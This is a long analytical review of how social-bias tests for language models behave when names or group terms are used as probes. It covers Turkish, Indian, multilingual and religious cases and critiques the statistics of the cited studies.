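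If both lists kept the same Turkish pronouns, the effect of this overlap would depend on whether the group terms were the target sets or the attribute sets. In the English science/arts test they are the attribute sets, so identical words in the two lists cancel out of each target word's score. Every score shrinks to five eighths of what the five kinship words alone would give, and because the factor is the same for all of them, d does not change.

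In the career/family test, the group terms are the target sets, so words that appear in both sets lower d. If five male terms score +0.10, five female terms score −0.10 and the three shared pronouns score zero in both lists, d is 1.53 instead of the maximum of 1.94, and p rises from 0.00008 to 0.0016.

Dropping the pronouns avoids this but leaves only five terms on each side. Ten terms can be split into two lists of five in 252 ways, so p cannot be lower than 0.004. The effect size d needed for significance at the 0.01 level rises from about 1.16 to about 1.47.

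The remaining terms also overlap more than in English. *Erkek* means both *male* and *man*, and *kız* means both *girl* and *daughter*. The usual words for *brother* and *sister* are *erkek kardeş* and *kız kardeş*, literally "male sibling" and "girl sibling". An oddity in how a model represents *kız* could therefore affect several items in the female list.

Gender-neutral pronouns may also weaken the connection between names and group terms. English writers who mention Amy soon refer to her as *she*, which repeatedly links the name to a gendered word. Turkish writers who mention Zeynep use *o* or leave the pronoun out, so a model trained on Turkish gets fewer direct clues that Zeynep is a woman. Researchers could test whether this matters by measuring how well a direction built from Turkish group terms classifies Turkish names, as An and colleagues did for English.

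### What to do with the names

A translator also has to decide what to do with names like John and Amy. *AraWEAT* leaves out every test that uses names. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated WEAT into six languages, including Turkish, but kept the English names. They had to drop the race and age tests because most of the American names were missing from the vocabularies of the other languages. They kept the career/family test because names such as Paul and Lisa are common enough to appear in those vocabularies.

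On word vectors from Turkish Wikipedia, that test gave an effect size of 1.85, slightly above the 1.83 for English. But people named John or Amy in a Turkish encyclopedia are mostly foreigners, so the score may reflect how Turkish editors write about foreigners more than how they write about Turks.

Caglidil and colleagues replaced the names with Turkish ones, such as Mustafa, Orhan and Mehmet for men and Zeynep, Elif, Selin and Fatma for women. Turkish names suit a test of Turkish stereotypes much better, but they have their own associations with age, class and religion, which makes the scores harder to compare with the English ones.

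Many Turkish names are also ordinary words. Barış means "peace" and Sevgi means "love", both of which are among the pleasant words in the English tests. If a list includes such names, a test of pleasantness partly measures their meanings. Swinger and colleagues removed names that are also ordinary words from their American data.

### The tests and models

Caglidil, a native speaker of Turkish, or another native-speaking member of the team translated the tests by hand. The result was 37 tests containing about 2,900 entries. They fall into two families:

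| Family | Comparison | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Caliskan tests | Men and women; career and family (6) | names, group terms, religious names |
| Caliskan tests | Men and women; science and arts (8) | names, group terms, religious names |
| Caliskan tests | Turkish and Kurdish people; pleasant and unpleasant words (4) | names |
| Double-bind tests | Men and women; competence or likability | names, religious names |

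Each Caliskan test has a word version and a sentence version. The sentences are short, such as "Bu Mustafa" ("This is Mustafa") and "Selin burada" ("Selin is here"). Caglidil and colleagues acknowledge that such simple sentences don't capture an important feature of Turkish, which builds long words by adding suffixes. *Evlerinizden*, for example, means "from your houses".

The article reports a total of 24 Caliskan tests, counting six versions of each. The three tests it describes would make only 18, so there may be a fourth that it does not describe. If so, the results of that test could strengthen or weaken the case for the reversal.

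The seven models were:

| Model | Training languages | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| BERTurk base, cased and uncased | Turkish | 32,000 |
| BERTurk large, cased and uncased | Turkish | 128,000 |
| Multilingual BERT, cased and uncased | many | 119,000 |
| mT5 base | many | 250,000 |

BERTurk is a Turkish version of BERT. The vocabularies of multilingual BERT and mT5, both from Google, are large but cover many languages, whereas BERTurk uses its whole vocabulary for Turkish. A Turkish name is therefore more likely to be a single token in the large BERTurk than in multilingual BERT.

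### How strong the evidence for the reversal is

The main evidence is a chart of p-values for selected tests. According to the text, the chart covers the career/family test with mixed names and religious names, and the science/arts test with names and group terms. If so, readers can compare names with group terms only on the science/arts test. The text gives no effect sizes for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the results differed.

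The text and the caption also disagree. In the caption, Caglidil and colleagues attribute the reversal to the WEAT tests, their name for the tests on single words. In the text, they write that multilingual models gave no significant results on single words in the science/arts test, but much more significant ones in sentences. If so, the tests with group terms showed no significant bias in those models at the word level. Perhaps they use "WEAT" loosely in the caption for both kinds of test, or the p-values were lower for group terms than for names but still not significant, which would be very weak evidence of a reversal.

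The labels raise another problem. Caglidil and colleagues describe the "b" versions as the ones with group terms. That is true of the English career/family test, but in the English science/arts test the "b" version uses names:

| Test | English files | Description in the Turkish study |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | names | names |
| 6b | group terms | group terms |
| 8 | group terms | names |
| 8b | names | group terms |

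Caglidil and colleagues may have renamed the versions deliberately, which would not be an error. But if they kept the English files under their original labels, the chart's results for names and group terms on the science/arts test would be switched. The Turkish-only models would then show bias with group terms and the multilingual models with names, the opposite of the reported pattern. The article prints no word lists for this test, so readers would need the test files to tell which probe each label refers to.

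The two conventions are easy to mix up. In the appendix of *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, a table says that test 8 uses group terms and test 8b uses names, but the word lists beside it show names for test 8 and group terms for test 8b.

Even with the labels settled, a significant result for only one probe would not show that the probes differ. Suppose a science/arts test has 112 sentences in each list and gives d = 0.35 with group terms and d = 0.20 with names. The p-values are about 0.004 and 0.07, so only the group terms would pass the 0.01 threshold. But the difference between the scores is 0.15, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.19 that chance alone would produce in that difference if the scores were independent.

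In practice the scores are not independent, because both versions use the same science and arts words. A direct test can take advantage of this. For each of these words w, divide its score with each probe by the standard deviation of that probe's scores, then subtract:

D(w) = s(w) with group terms / σ with group terms − s(w) with names / σ with names

The difference between the two effect sizes equals the average of D over the science words minus its average over the arts words. Shuffling the words between the science and arts lists shows how often chance produces a difference that large. Caglidil and colleagues do not report this test for any model.

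This test would still apply only to the names and group terms used, so even a tiny p-value would not show whether other Turkish names give the same result.

Running 37 tests on seven models gives 259 results, which is a further reason for caution. If none of the models had any bias, about 13 results would still be significant at the 0.05 level and two or three at 0.01. Caglidil and colleagues discuss results at the 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 levels and do not mention a correction for multiple testing, such as the one May and colleagues applied.

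### Capital letters matter too

The claim that Turkish-only models show bias with names also seems to depend mostly on two of the four models. The cased versions of BERTurk, which distinguish capital letters, gave few significant results, while the uncased versions gave many more. Both kinds were trained only on Turkish, so the number of training languages cannot explain this difference.

Caglidil and colleagues had expected the opposite. They say that uncased models remove marks such as those on *ş* and *ö*, which merges some unrelated words. For example, *öl* ("die") becomes *ol* ("be"). They thought this loss of information would make stereotypes harder to detect, and they do not explain the result.

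Names that are also ordinary words might be part of the reason. An uncased model cannot distinguish the name Barış from the noun *barış*, but a cased model can in the middle of a sentence. If the lists contain such names, the two versions of BERTurk are effectively tested on different things. Rerunning the tests without these names would show whether this matters.

The large BERTurk models also showed stronger bias than the base models. Caglidil and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up more bias from their training text, or that the base models had not learned enough about some of the words. The large models also have four times the vocabulary, so they probably split fewer names into pieces, and the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

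### Why multilingual models might respond more to group terms

If the reversal is real, one likely reason is that multilingual models represent Turkish names poorly. Caglidil and colleagues estimate that English had about 33 times as much training text as Turkish, though they could not find exact figures for every model. Words like *woman* and *mother* appear in all kinds of text, but any one name is much rarer. A model trained on little Turkish could therefore learn the group terms well but not the names. Later tests with Indian names examine this problem more directly.

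English stereotypes may also affect the Turkish group terms in a multilingual model. Such a model tends to give words with the same meaning similar vectors, so *kadın* may pick up associations from *woman*. The name Zeynep has no English counterpart, so it can't pick up associations this way.

Lauscher and Glavaš found something similar in older word vectors. They aligned the vectors of two languages so that translations lay close together, then took the target words from one language and the attribute words from the other. Across their six tests, the average effect size was 0.88 for Turkish alone and 1.56 for English alone. With Turkish targets and English attributes, it was 1.41. The combined scores generally fell between those of the two languages.

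This is suggestive at best. The six averages include tests on flowers and insects, and on musical instruments and weapons, which have nothing to do with social groups. Multilingual BERT is also trained on its languages together, whereas Lauscher and Glavaš aligned vectors that were computed separately for each language.

Their results suggest that Turkish text does contain the science/arts stereotype. With translated group terms, Turkish word vectors scored 1.72 on that test, the highest of the seven languages. If BERTurk really shows no bias with group terms, the model or the test is a more likely reason than a lack of the stereotype in Turkish writing. But the same vectors scored −0.88 on the mathematics/arts test, which should give a similar result. Conflicts between these two tests are therefore not limited to English or to newer models.

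A tester could check whether familiarity or stereotypes borrowed from English matter more by putting English and Turkish names into the same Turkish sentences and running them through multilingual BERT. If the test found bias with John and Amy but not with Mehmet and Zeynep, the weakness would lie in the Turkish names rather than in using names as a probe. Comparing common Turkish names with rare ones would help separate the effect of familiarity from the influence of English.

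Caglidil and colleagues also conclude that the Turkish-only models are less biased overall than the multilingual ones. They contrast this with Jaimeen Ahn and Alice Oh's (2021) suggestion that training on many languages could offset the ethnic bias of each one, at least for languages with plenty of training text. But Caglidil and colleagues base their conclusion largely on which results were significant, and May and colleagues had strongly warned against using the number of significant associations to measure how biased a model is.

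### Religious names in a gender test

Caglidil and colleagues created an extra version of each test with only traditional Muslim names. These versions measure gender bias, not bias against Muslims, because they compare male Muslim names with female ones. A test of religious bias would have to compare Muslim names with names from another religion.

They expected these names to show more gender bias than a mix of traditional and modern names, and they report that the results became more significant in most tests. The effect sizes they give come from the double-bind test on competence, with the names in either bland sentences or sentences that mention a job, such as "Mehmet is an engineer".

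| BERTurk model | Sentences | Mixed names | Religious names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, uncased | bland | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Large, uncased | bland | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Large | engineer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Religious names raised the score in two cases and lowered it in the third. The largest change was 0.08, far less than the difference of about 0.7 that could arise by chance from which eight names were chosen. Overlap between the lists would reduce the 0.7, but changes this small are still no evidence that religious names matter.

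The mixed names probably overlap considerably with the religious ones. Examples of the mixed names include Mustafa and Mehmet, which both refer to the prophet Muhammad, and Fatma and Zeynep, the Turkish forms of two of his daughters' names. Switching to religious names may therefore have replaced only part of each list.

Any real difference would also have several possible causes. Traditional names tend to belong to older people, and they may appear more often in the training text, which would give a model more chance to learn who has them. Caglidil and colleagues attribute the stronger results to the names being old and rooted in religion, but the test does not separate these properties from how often the names appear in the training text.

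The p-values are also puzzling. For bland sentences, Caglidil and colleagues report p = 0.1 for the base model's effect of 0.74 and p < 0.01 for the large model's 1.05. If each list had 64 bland sentences, as in English, an effect of 0.74 would have a p-value of about 0.00001. The English engineer test had only eight sentences per list, and with that many, an effect of 0.42 would have a p-value of about 0.2. But Caglidil and colleagues report 0.42 as significant at 0.05, and the 0.50 with religious names as significant at 0.01.

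These figures would fit lists of about ten bland sentences and about fifty engineer sentences, roughly the reverse of the English design. The Turkish lists may have different lengths, which the article does not give. Until someone checks the lengths, the change from 0.05 to 0.01 is less informative than the two effect sizes, which are almost equal.

Caglidil and colleagues also conclude that context neither increases nor decreases this bias, because they found it in both kinds of sentence. But the large model scored 1.05 in bland sentences and only 0.42 in engineer sentences, so mentioning the job seems to have weakened the association considerably.

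The clearest sign that the effect of religious names is unstable came from multilingual BERT, in likability tests that use longer descriptions of an assistant vice president at an aircraft company. May and colleagues wrote several versions of this text. The longest describes the job in detail and reports an excellent performance review, while the shortest leaves out the review as a control.

The cased model showed significant bias with mixed names (effect sizes above 1.0, significant at 0.01) but not with religious names. The uncased model showed the opposite pattern. If religious names reliably brought out gender bias, the result should not reverse when a model ignores capital letters. A significant result in the shortest version would not demonstrate a double bind, because that version never mentions the woman's success.

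### Kurdish names

The original test 4 compares European American and African American names. Caglidil and colleagues replaced them with Turkish and Kurdish names because discrimination against Kurds is more relevant in Turkey. Their version measures whether the Turkish names lie closer than the Kurdish ones to pleasant words such as *love* and *peace*.

Six of the seven models showed no significant bias against the Kurdish names. Caglidil and colleagues report p-values of about 1 in almost all these tests and interpret them as showing almost no association between the names and pleasantness. If the values are in fact close to 1, that interpretation is wrong. The permutation test is one-sided, so when two lists do not differ, p can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages one half. A value near 1 means that almost every random split favoured the first list more than the real split did.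 If the lists follow the order of the English test, the Kurdish names were closer to pleasant words than the Turkish names were.

This would not show that the models are biased in favour of Kurds. If the models split most Kurdish names into pieces but keep most Turkish ones whole, this alone could shift all the Kurdish names in the same direction. A two-sided test and the average similarities for each list would show whether there is a consistent difference and where it comes from.

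The exception was mT5, which linked the Turkish names more closely to pleasant words in sentences, with an effect size of 0.35. Caglidil and colleagues give its p-value as 0.05 in one place and 0.01 in another. With an effect of 0.35, the p-value would reach 0.05 at about 45 sentences per list and 0.01 at about 90, so the length of the lists could show which value is correct.

Testing seven models on both words and sentences gives 14 results, which affects how surprising a significant one is. If the results were independent and no model had any bias, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 51%, and the chance of at least one below 0.01 would be about 13%.

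Caglidil and colleagues suggest that mT5 learned this bias from its training text, a large collection of web pages called mC4. They describe mC4 as more political than the other models' training data and say it contains hate speech. They thought its Kurdish pages might offset the bias, but mC4 has about 133 million Turkish documents and only about 400,000 Kurdish ones, so they think the Turkish text dominated.

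The Kurdish pages may instead have made a bias easier to detect. mT5 may have learned enough from them to associate Kurdish names with Kurds, whereas the other models may not have recognised the names at all. In that case, mT5 need not be more prejudiced than the others.

Many Kurds have names, such as Mehmet, that are also common among Turks, so the test covers only Kurds whose names mark them as Kurdish. It also works only if the model has learned to recognise those names. Caglidil and colleagues acknowledge that their result might be misleading because they did not check whether the names appear often enough in the training text. They did not check this for the names in the gender tests either.

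## Indian names in multilingual models: when a model does not know the names

A test that uses names can detect gender bias only if the model links those names to men and women. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022), a study focused on India, tested two multilingual models with American and Indian names. Which model looked more biased depended on the names used.

The models were multilingual BERT and MuRIL, which has the same design but learned from more Indian text. Both are now obsolete.

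### How the DisCo metric works

Bhatt and colleagues used DisCo (Discovery of Correlations), which Webster, Wang and colleagues had introduced for English in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). DisCo takes its attribute words from the model, whereas in WEAT and SEAT the tester chooses them in advance.

DisCo uses templates with two blanks, such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college". The tester fills the first blank with each name from a male and a female list, and keeps the model's three most likely words for the second. A chi-squared test then checks whether each word appears more often with one gender than chance would explain, using a stricter threshold because many words are tested. The DisCo score is the average number of words per template that are significantly associated with one gender. In BERT and ALBERT, *art* and *music* were consistently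 gendered as subjects of study.

Webster and colleagues made one version with American given names and one with group terms, such as "the poetess". The scores for six models were:

| Model | Names | Group terms |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| ALBERT large | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| BERT small | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT medium | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT base | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| BERT large | 3.4 | 1.0 |

When Webster and colleagues grouped the names and terms at random instead of by gender, the score was never above 0.1, so the name scores are not due to chance. The gap between the two columns is less certain, because longer lists make it easier for a word to pass the test. Far more American names than English nouns are clearly male or female, so the name list may have been much longer. If it was, part of the gap comes from its length.

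The choice of probe also changed how well an attempt to remove bias seemed to work. Webster and colleagues retrained the large BERT on text that included copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as *woman* for *man*, but the names left unchanged. Its score fell from 1.0 to 0.1 with group terms, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with names.

### American and Indian names in two models

Bhatt and colleagues ran DisCo with 300 American names, such as Mary and John, and 300 Indian names, such as Rahul and Pooja, which they collected from Wikipedia. MuRIL seemed less biased than multilingual BERT with American names but showed more gender associations with Indian names. List length cannot explain the reversal, since the two lists were equally long. Bhatt and colleagues give the scores only in a chart.

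Bhatt and colleagues' explanation is that MuRIL had become better at recognising Indian names and had also learned more stereotypes about the people who have them. MuRIL does find names in text much better than multilingual BERT, by 20% on one benchmark. But a model can recognise *Pooja* as a name without associating it with women. A more direct check would be to have each model fill the blank in "Pooja said that [BLANK] was tired" and count how often it ranks *she* above *he*. The paper does not report such a check.

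There are two possible explanations for why multilingual BERT showed fewer gender associations with Indian names than with American ones. It may not have learned which Indian names were male and which female, or it may have learned this but picked up fewer stereotypes about Indian men and women. The first seems likely to be at least part of the reason, because the templates were the same for both lists and the model had plenty of gender associations with American names. If it had learned that Pooja was a woman's name, some of its associations with Mary should have carried over.

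DisCo also counts every word that differs by gender, whether or not it matches a stereotype. Bhatt and colleagues call MuRIL's associations stereotypical, but the metric cannot show this.

### How ignorance hides a stereotype

An invented example shows how much a stereotype can shrink when a model is unsure of the names. Suppose a model offers *art* as a college subject for 50% of the people it takes to be women and 20% of those it takes to be men. If it guesses the gender of a share q of the names correctly in both lists, the gap between the lists is:

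gap between female and male names = (2q − 1) × 30 percentage points

With 150 names in each list, the results would be:

| Gender guessed correctly | *Art* for female names | *Art* for male names | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 0.00000005 |
| 75% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 0.0065 |
| 60% | 38% | 32% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 1 |

The stereotype is equally strong in every row. With 100 words to test, the corrected threshold would be 0.0005, so *art* would count as gendered only in the first row. Even a model that gets three quarters of the names right would seem unbiased on this word.

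A low score with names can mean that the model has no stereotype or that it doesn't know the names. A model that doesn't know the names could still treat women unfairly when the text shows their gender in another way, for instance with *she* or *Mrs*. A high score is more informative, because a model that guesses at random cannot produce a consistent difference between the lists.

### Group terms for religion, caste and region

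Bhatt and colleagues also tested group terms, but in a different model, so the results can't be compared with those for names. The model, a sentiment classifier built on a smaller version of BERT, rates how positive or negative a sentence is. They took 1,200 English sentences from Indian news and magazine text, 200 for each of six religious terms, and replaced the term in each sentence with each of the other five. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so any change in the rating came from the term.

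Ratings fell with *muslim* and *hindu* and rose with *jain* and *christian*. Hindus are the majority in India and the other three groups are minorities, so this is not simply a bias against minorities. *Muslim* and *Hindu* may have lowered ratings because they appear more often in reports of conflict. *Jain* is much rarer in English text, so its rating might be higher partly because the classifier had learned little about Jains.

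The most negative caste terms were *dalit* and *obc* (Other Backward Classes, an official category), both of which refer to historically disadvantaged groups. Among the regional terms, *Mizoram* and *Telangana* lowered the rating, while *Rajasthan* and *Gujarat* raised it. The regional results are less reliable because there were only about ten sentences per term.

In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues again used multilingual BERT and MuRIL. Six Indian annotators judged whether pairs such as *Bengali* and *poet* were stereotypes in Indian society. The researchers then gave the models sentences like "[group] are most likely to work as [BLANK]" and checked whether the stereotypical word was among the five most likely answers. MuRIL produced stereotypes more often than multilingual BERT.

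These sentences contained no personal names, so what MuRIL learned about names cannot fully explain why it seems more biased with Indian material. It probably learned more Indian stereotypes. But multilingual BERT may also have learned less about group terms like *Bengali*.

*AmchiBias* (2026) tests language models for bias about social groups in the Indian state of Goa. It measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a matching alternative, so a score of 50% means no preference. In English, all five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% on caste. In Konkani, the main local language, MuRIL scored 51.5% and two versions of IndicBERT, another model for Indian languages, scored about 44%. One explanation *AmchiBias* offers is that Konkani caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, differ from the words the models mostly saw in training. Multilingual BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual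 model, were barely better than chance at modelling Konkani, so their scores near 50% don't show that they were fair.

### Choosing names that the model has seen

One way to avoid unfamiliar names is to count them in the training text. Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *IndiBias*, did this for MuRIL and IndicBERT. They used the 14 most frequent names for each of four groups, Hindu and Muslim men and women, and ran the career/family version of SEAT in English and Hindi. Eight models had learned from Hindi text:

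| Model | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| IndicBERT | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| mGPT | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| XLM-R | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| mBART | 0.34 | −0.28 |
| Bernice | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| mT5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The two Indian models had the highest scores in both languages. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that this stereotype may be stronger in India than in the West. But they chose names that were frequent in these two models' training text and did not check how frequent they were in the other models' training text. The Indian models may have scored higher simply because the names appeared more often in their training.

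Another test in the same work by Sahoo and colleagues supports this explanation, at least for MuRIL. It measured how often each model preferred a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one. The gender pairs mostly differ in words like *he* and *she* or *a man* and *a woman*, though some use Indian names. MuRIL preferred the stereotype in 52.6% of English pairs and XLM-R in 53.9%. In Hindi, both scored about 54%. So MuRIL did not seem more biased than XLM-R when most sentences stated gender explicitly, although its English SEAT score with names was twice as high. This comparison is indirect, because the two tests also differ in method and in the stereotypes they cover.

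Group terms pose a separate problem in Hindi, where *vah* means both *he* and *she*. Many English pairs became identical in translation until the team replaced the pronouns with phrases for *a man* and *a woman*. For a similar reason, Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023) used only names when they extended DisCo to six Indian languages in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*. They reasoned that names mostly indicate gender in every language, while nouns and pronouns may be gender-neutral in some.

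The study used a version of DisCo that runs from 0, for no gendered answers, to 1. XLM-R scored 0.89 on average in the six Indian languages and 0.78 in English, IndicBERT scored 0.83 and 0.70, and multilingual BERT scored 0.81 and 0.88. Only multilingual BERT scored lower in the Indian languages than in English, as one would expect if it had learned Indian names less well.

Two features of the design make this hard to confirm. Hindi verbs can change with the gender of the subject, so Vashishtha and colleagues needed separate male and female versions of sentences such as "[PERSON] likes to [BLANK]". A model that has never seen the name can still infer the gender from the verb. The name lists also varied in length, from 19 pairs in Tamil to 164 in Hindi. XLM-R had its highest scores in Tamil and Bengali, the languages with the fewest pairs, and its lowest Indian-language score in Hindi, which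 had the most. List length may therefore have affected the scores, and Vashishtha and colleagues report no check with random groups like the one in the original DisCo experiments.

### Weaker associations even for flowers

Multilingual models might score low on tests that use names for a reason unrelated to the names. In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) tested two preferences they expected to find in every culture, for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons. They used 16 kinds of word vectors in nine languages, including Turkish.

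Translated word lists can distort such tests. For example, *blade* in Spanish is *hoja*, which also means a sheet of paper. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño therefore asked native speakers to write their own lists and used 82 of these lists. Scores varied widely even among lists in the same language, so one list is not enough to represent a language.

Older vectors trained on one language showed the expected preferences. These preferences were weaker in monolingual BERT models and weaker still in multilingual models such as multilingual BERT and XLM-R. In some languages, the multilingual models even placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant words.

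It is less clear that training on many languages caused this, because the ready-made models also differ in other ways. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained their own older-style word vectors on equal amounts of text, for each language alone and for two or nine languages together. Adding languages usually lowered the scores, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The researchers also looked for other causes. Differences in how often pleasant and unpleasant words appeared in the training text explained almost none of the variation across all the lists. Scores tended to be lower where a model arranged a language's words less like those of English, but this explained only about a tenth of the variation. The researchers suspect that splitting words into pieces also plays a part, but did not test this. The tests also used single words outside a sentence, which is an unusual input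 for models like BERT.

A general weakening could explain why multilingual models give low scores with names, but it could not by itself explain the Turkish reversal, because it should lower the scores for group terms too. For group terms to score higher than names, the scores for names would have to fall further. That could happen if splitting is the cause, since a multilingual model is more likely to split *Zeynep* than a common word like *kadın* (woman). The weakening and the model's poor knowledge of names would then be closely related, because tokenizers split rare words.

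### Tests in 24 languages

A tester can check for general weakening by running the flower test on the same model. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) did this with WEATHub, a dataset that extends WEAT to 24 languages. In Turkish, a monolingual model showed significant preferences for flowers and for instruments, while DistilmBERT, a compressed version of multilingual BERT, showed neither. As with BLOOM, a tester could learn little about Turkish names from a low score on such a model.

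WEATHub leaves out the original tests that compare European American and African American names because Mukherjee and colleagues considered them irrelevant to most other cultures and difficult to translate. They kept names for the career/family test and group terms for the mathematics and science tests, so these tests still differ in both probe and stereotype, now in 24 more languages. Still, comparing monolingual with multilingual models on each test gives some indication of whether multilingual training degrades names as probes more than group terms.

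In Hindi and Marathi, monolingual models gave the largest effects on the career/family test, while DistilmBERT did about as well as they did on the mathematics and science tests. One would expect this if multilingual models know group terms better than names, but the monolingual models also did better on a test about mental and physical illness, which uses no names. In Chinese, by contrast, DistilmBERT showed a significant bias on the career/family test, whereas the monolingual model did so only with some ways of extracting the vectors.

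Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested DistilmBERT for religious bias in Hindi, with surnames and with religious terms. The effect size was 1.41 (p = 0.001) for surnames and 0.97 (p = 0.02) for religious terms. Names were therefore the stronger probe in at least one non-English test of a multilingual model, contrary to the Turkish result. However, Indian surnames often indicate caste as well as religion, which may have raised the surname effect size. In Bengali, only the religious terms gave a significant result, and it was in the opposite direction.

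In *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025) ran each of the three gender tests in Italian with only one kind of probe. Matched comparisons of names and group terms outside English are therefore still rare, and no one has reproduced the Turkish reversal in another language.

### The same names in different scripts

Writing a name in another script can also change what a model associates with it. *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) tested this in two chat models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The study combined 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of nine ethnic groups to make 45,000 full names. The models had to predict each person's score in a mathematics competition and rate how authentic the person was, from the name alone.

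The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai. In the Chinese and Thai prompts, the names appeared either in the Latin alphabet or in the script of the prompt. The five combinations of language and script, two questions and two models produced 900,000 answers in total. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo ranked the nine groups in each condition and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings have the same order.

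For mathematics, DeepSeek's rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.90 between all conditions. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second. GPT's rankings depended on the script:

| GPT conditions compared | Average correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|
| Latin script with Latin script | 0.94 |
| Chinese script with Thai script | 0.97 |
| Latin script with Chinese or Thai script | 0.66 |

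In Thai prompts, GPT ranked Chinese names first for mathematics when they were in Latin letters and sixth when in Thai script. Authenticity ratings changed more in both models. DeepSeek, also answering in Thai, ranked Thai names fifth in Latin letters and first in Thai script.

GPT's rankings in Chinese and Thai script were almost identical, which is hard to explain by a failure to recognise the names. If GPT had been guessing, the two rankings should have had little in common. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that the script acts as context, because text in different scripts comes from different cultures. GPT might also recognise some groups' names better than others' in both scripts. American names such as John, for example, have familiar Chinese and Thai spellings.

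Rankings also don't show how far apart the groups are. If a model recognised fewer names in one script, the groups' average scores would move closer together, but their order might stay the same. Group terms would help to separate these explanations, though Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo did not use any. A tester could add "a Chinese student" or "a Thai student" to the prompts, in the language of each prompt, while still varying the script of the name. If the ranking stopped depending on the script once the ethnicity was explicit, the script had probably affected which group GPT assigned the person to. If the ranking still changed with the script, the script was affecting how GPT judged people whose group the prompt had already stated.

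## Religion: names and religious labels as probes

*Amy* and *woman* suggest much the same kind of person, so a gender test can swap one for the other without changing the subject of the sentence. Names and group terms match less well for religion, because *Muslim* refers to someone who identifies with a faith, and a woman named *Fatima* may have no religion even if her parents probably did.

The word *Muslim* and the name *Fatima* also appear in different kinds of text. Writers tend to mention a person's religion when it matters to the story, so *Muslim* is common in text about worship, politics and conflict, whereas *Fatima* can also appear in a recipe or a list of exam results. This may be why *muslim* and *hindu* both lowered sentiment ratings in Bhatt and colleagues' Indian news sentences. Tests with the two words can therefore give different results without either being wrong, because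 a test with *Muslim* partly measures how people write about Islam, while a test with *Fatima* measures how a model treats someone whose name suggests they are Muslim.

Names also signal gender and ethnicity, and some are ambiguous about religion. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

### Violent stories about Muslims in GPT-3

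The best-known result on religious bias used only group terms. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and generated 100 continuations. They counted 66 as violent because the text contained words such as *shooting* or *killing*. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not repeating a few memorised headlines. Prompts naming other religious groups produced violent continuations much less often, with Christians second at about 15%.

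Counting keywords probably exaggerates these rates. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, read the violent completions of a later model and found that in 27% of them the person in the prompt was not the perpetrator. In another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same shares applied to GPT-3 and did not overlap, excluding both groups would leave about 38 of the 66 violent completions. The corrections were not specific to any religion, so the gap between Muslims and Christians would shrink in proportion but not disappear.

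### The same test with names

Hemmatian and Varshney then compared names with group terms. They tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained with human ratings to make its output less toxic. Some prompts used group terms, as in "A Muslim walked into a". Others used invented full names, such as Ayman Elamin, combining first and last names common among Muslims, Christians or Hindus. A third set used the names of American celebrities known for something other than violence.

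The table counts only completions in which the person in the prompt committed a violent crime. The totals are based on the assumption that each religion received a third of the prompts.

| Religion | Group terms | Common names | Celebrity names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 18 of 160 (11.3%) | 9 of 160 (5.6%) |
| Christian | 0 of 200 | 8 of 160 (5.0%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) |
| Hindu | 0 of 200 | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |

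Common names multiplied the odds of a violent completion by about eight. Hemmatian and Varshney conclude that names reveal a stronger bias against Muslims than group terms do. This holds in percentage points, since the gap between Muslims and the other two religions grew from 2.5 to 7.5 points, but not in relative terms, since Muslims accounted for all five violent completions with group terms and only 18 of the 30 with common names.

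Religious labels and names give about equally strong evidence that InstructGPT has some bias. With labels, all five violent completions were for Muslims. If the model had treated the three religions alike, the probability of this would be 1 in 243, or 0.004. With names, 18 of the 30 violent completions were for Muslims, and the probability of 18 or more would be 0.0025. The main benefit of using names was that they produced enough violent completions to estimate the size of the bias, for which five are too few.

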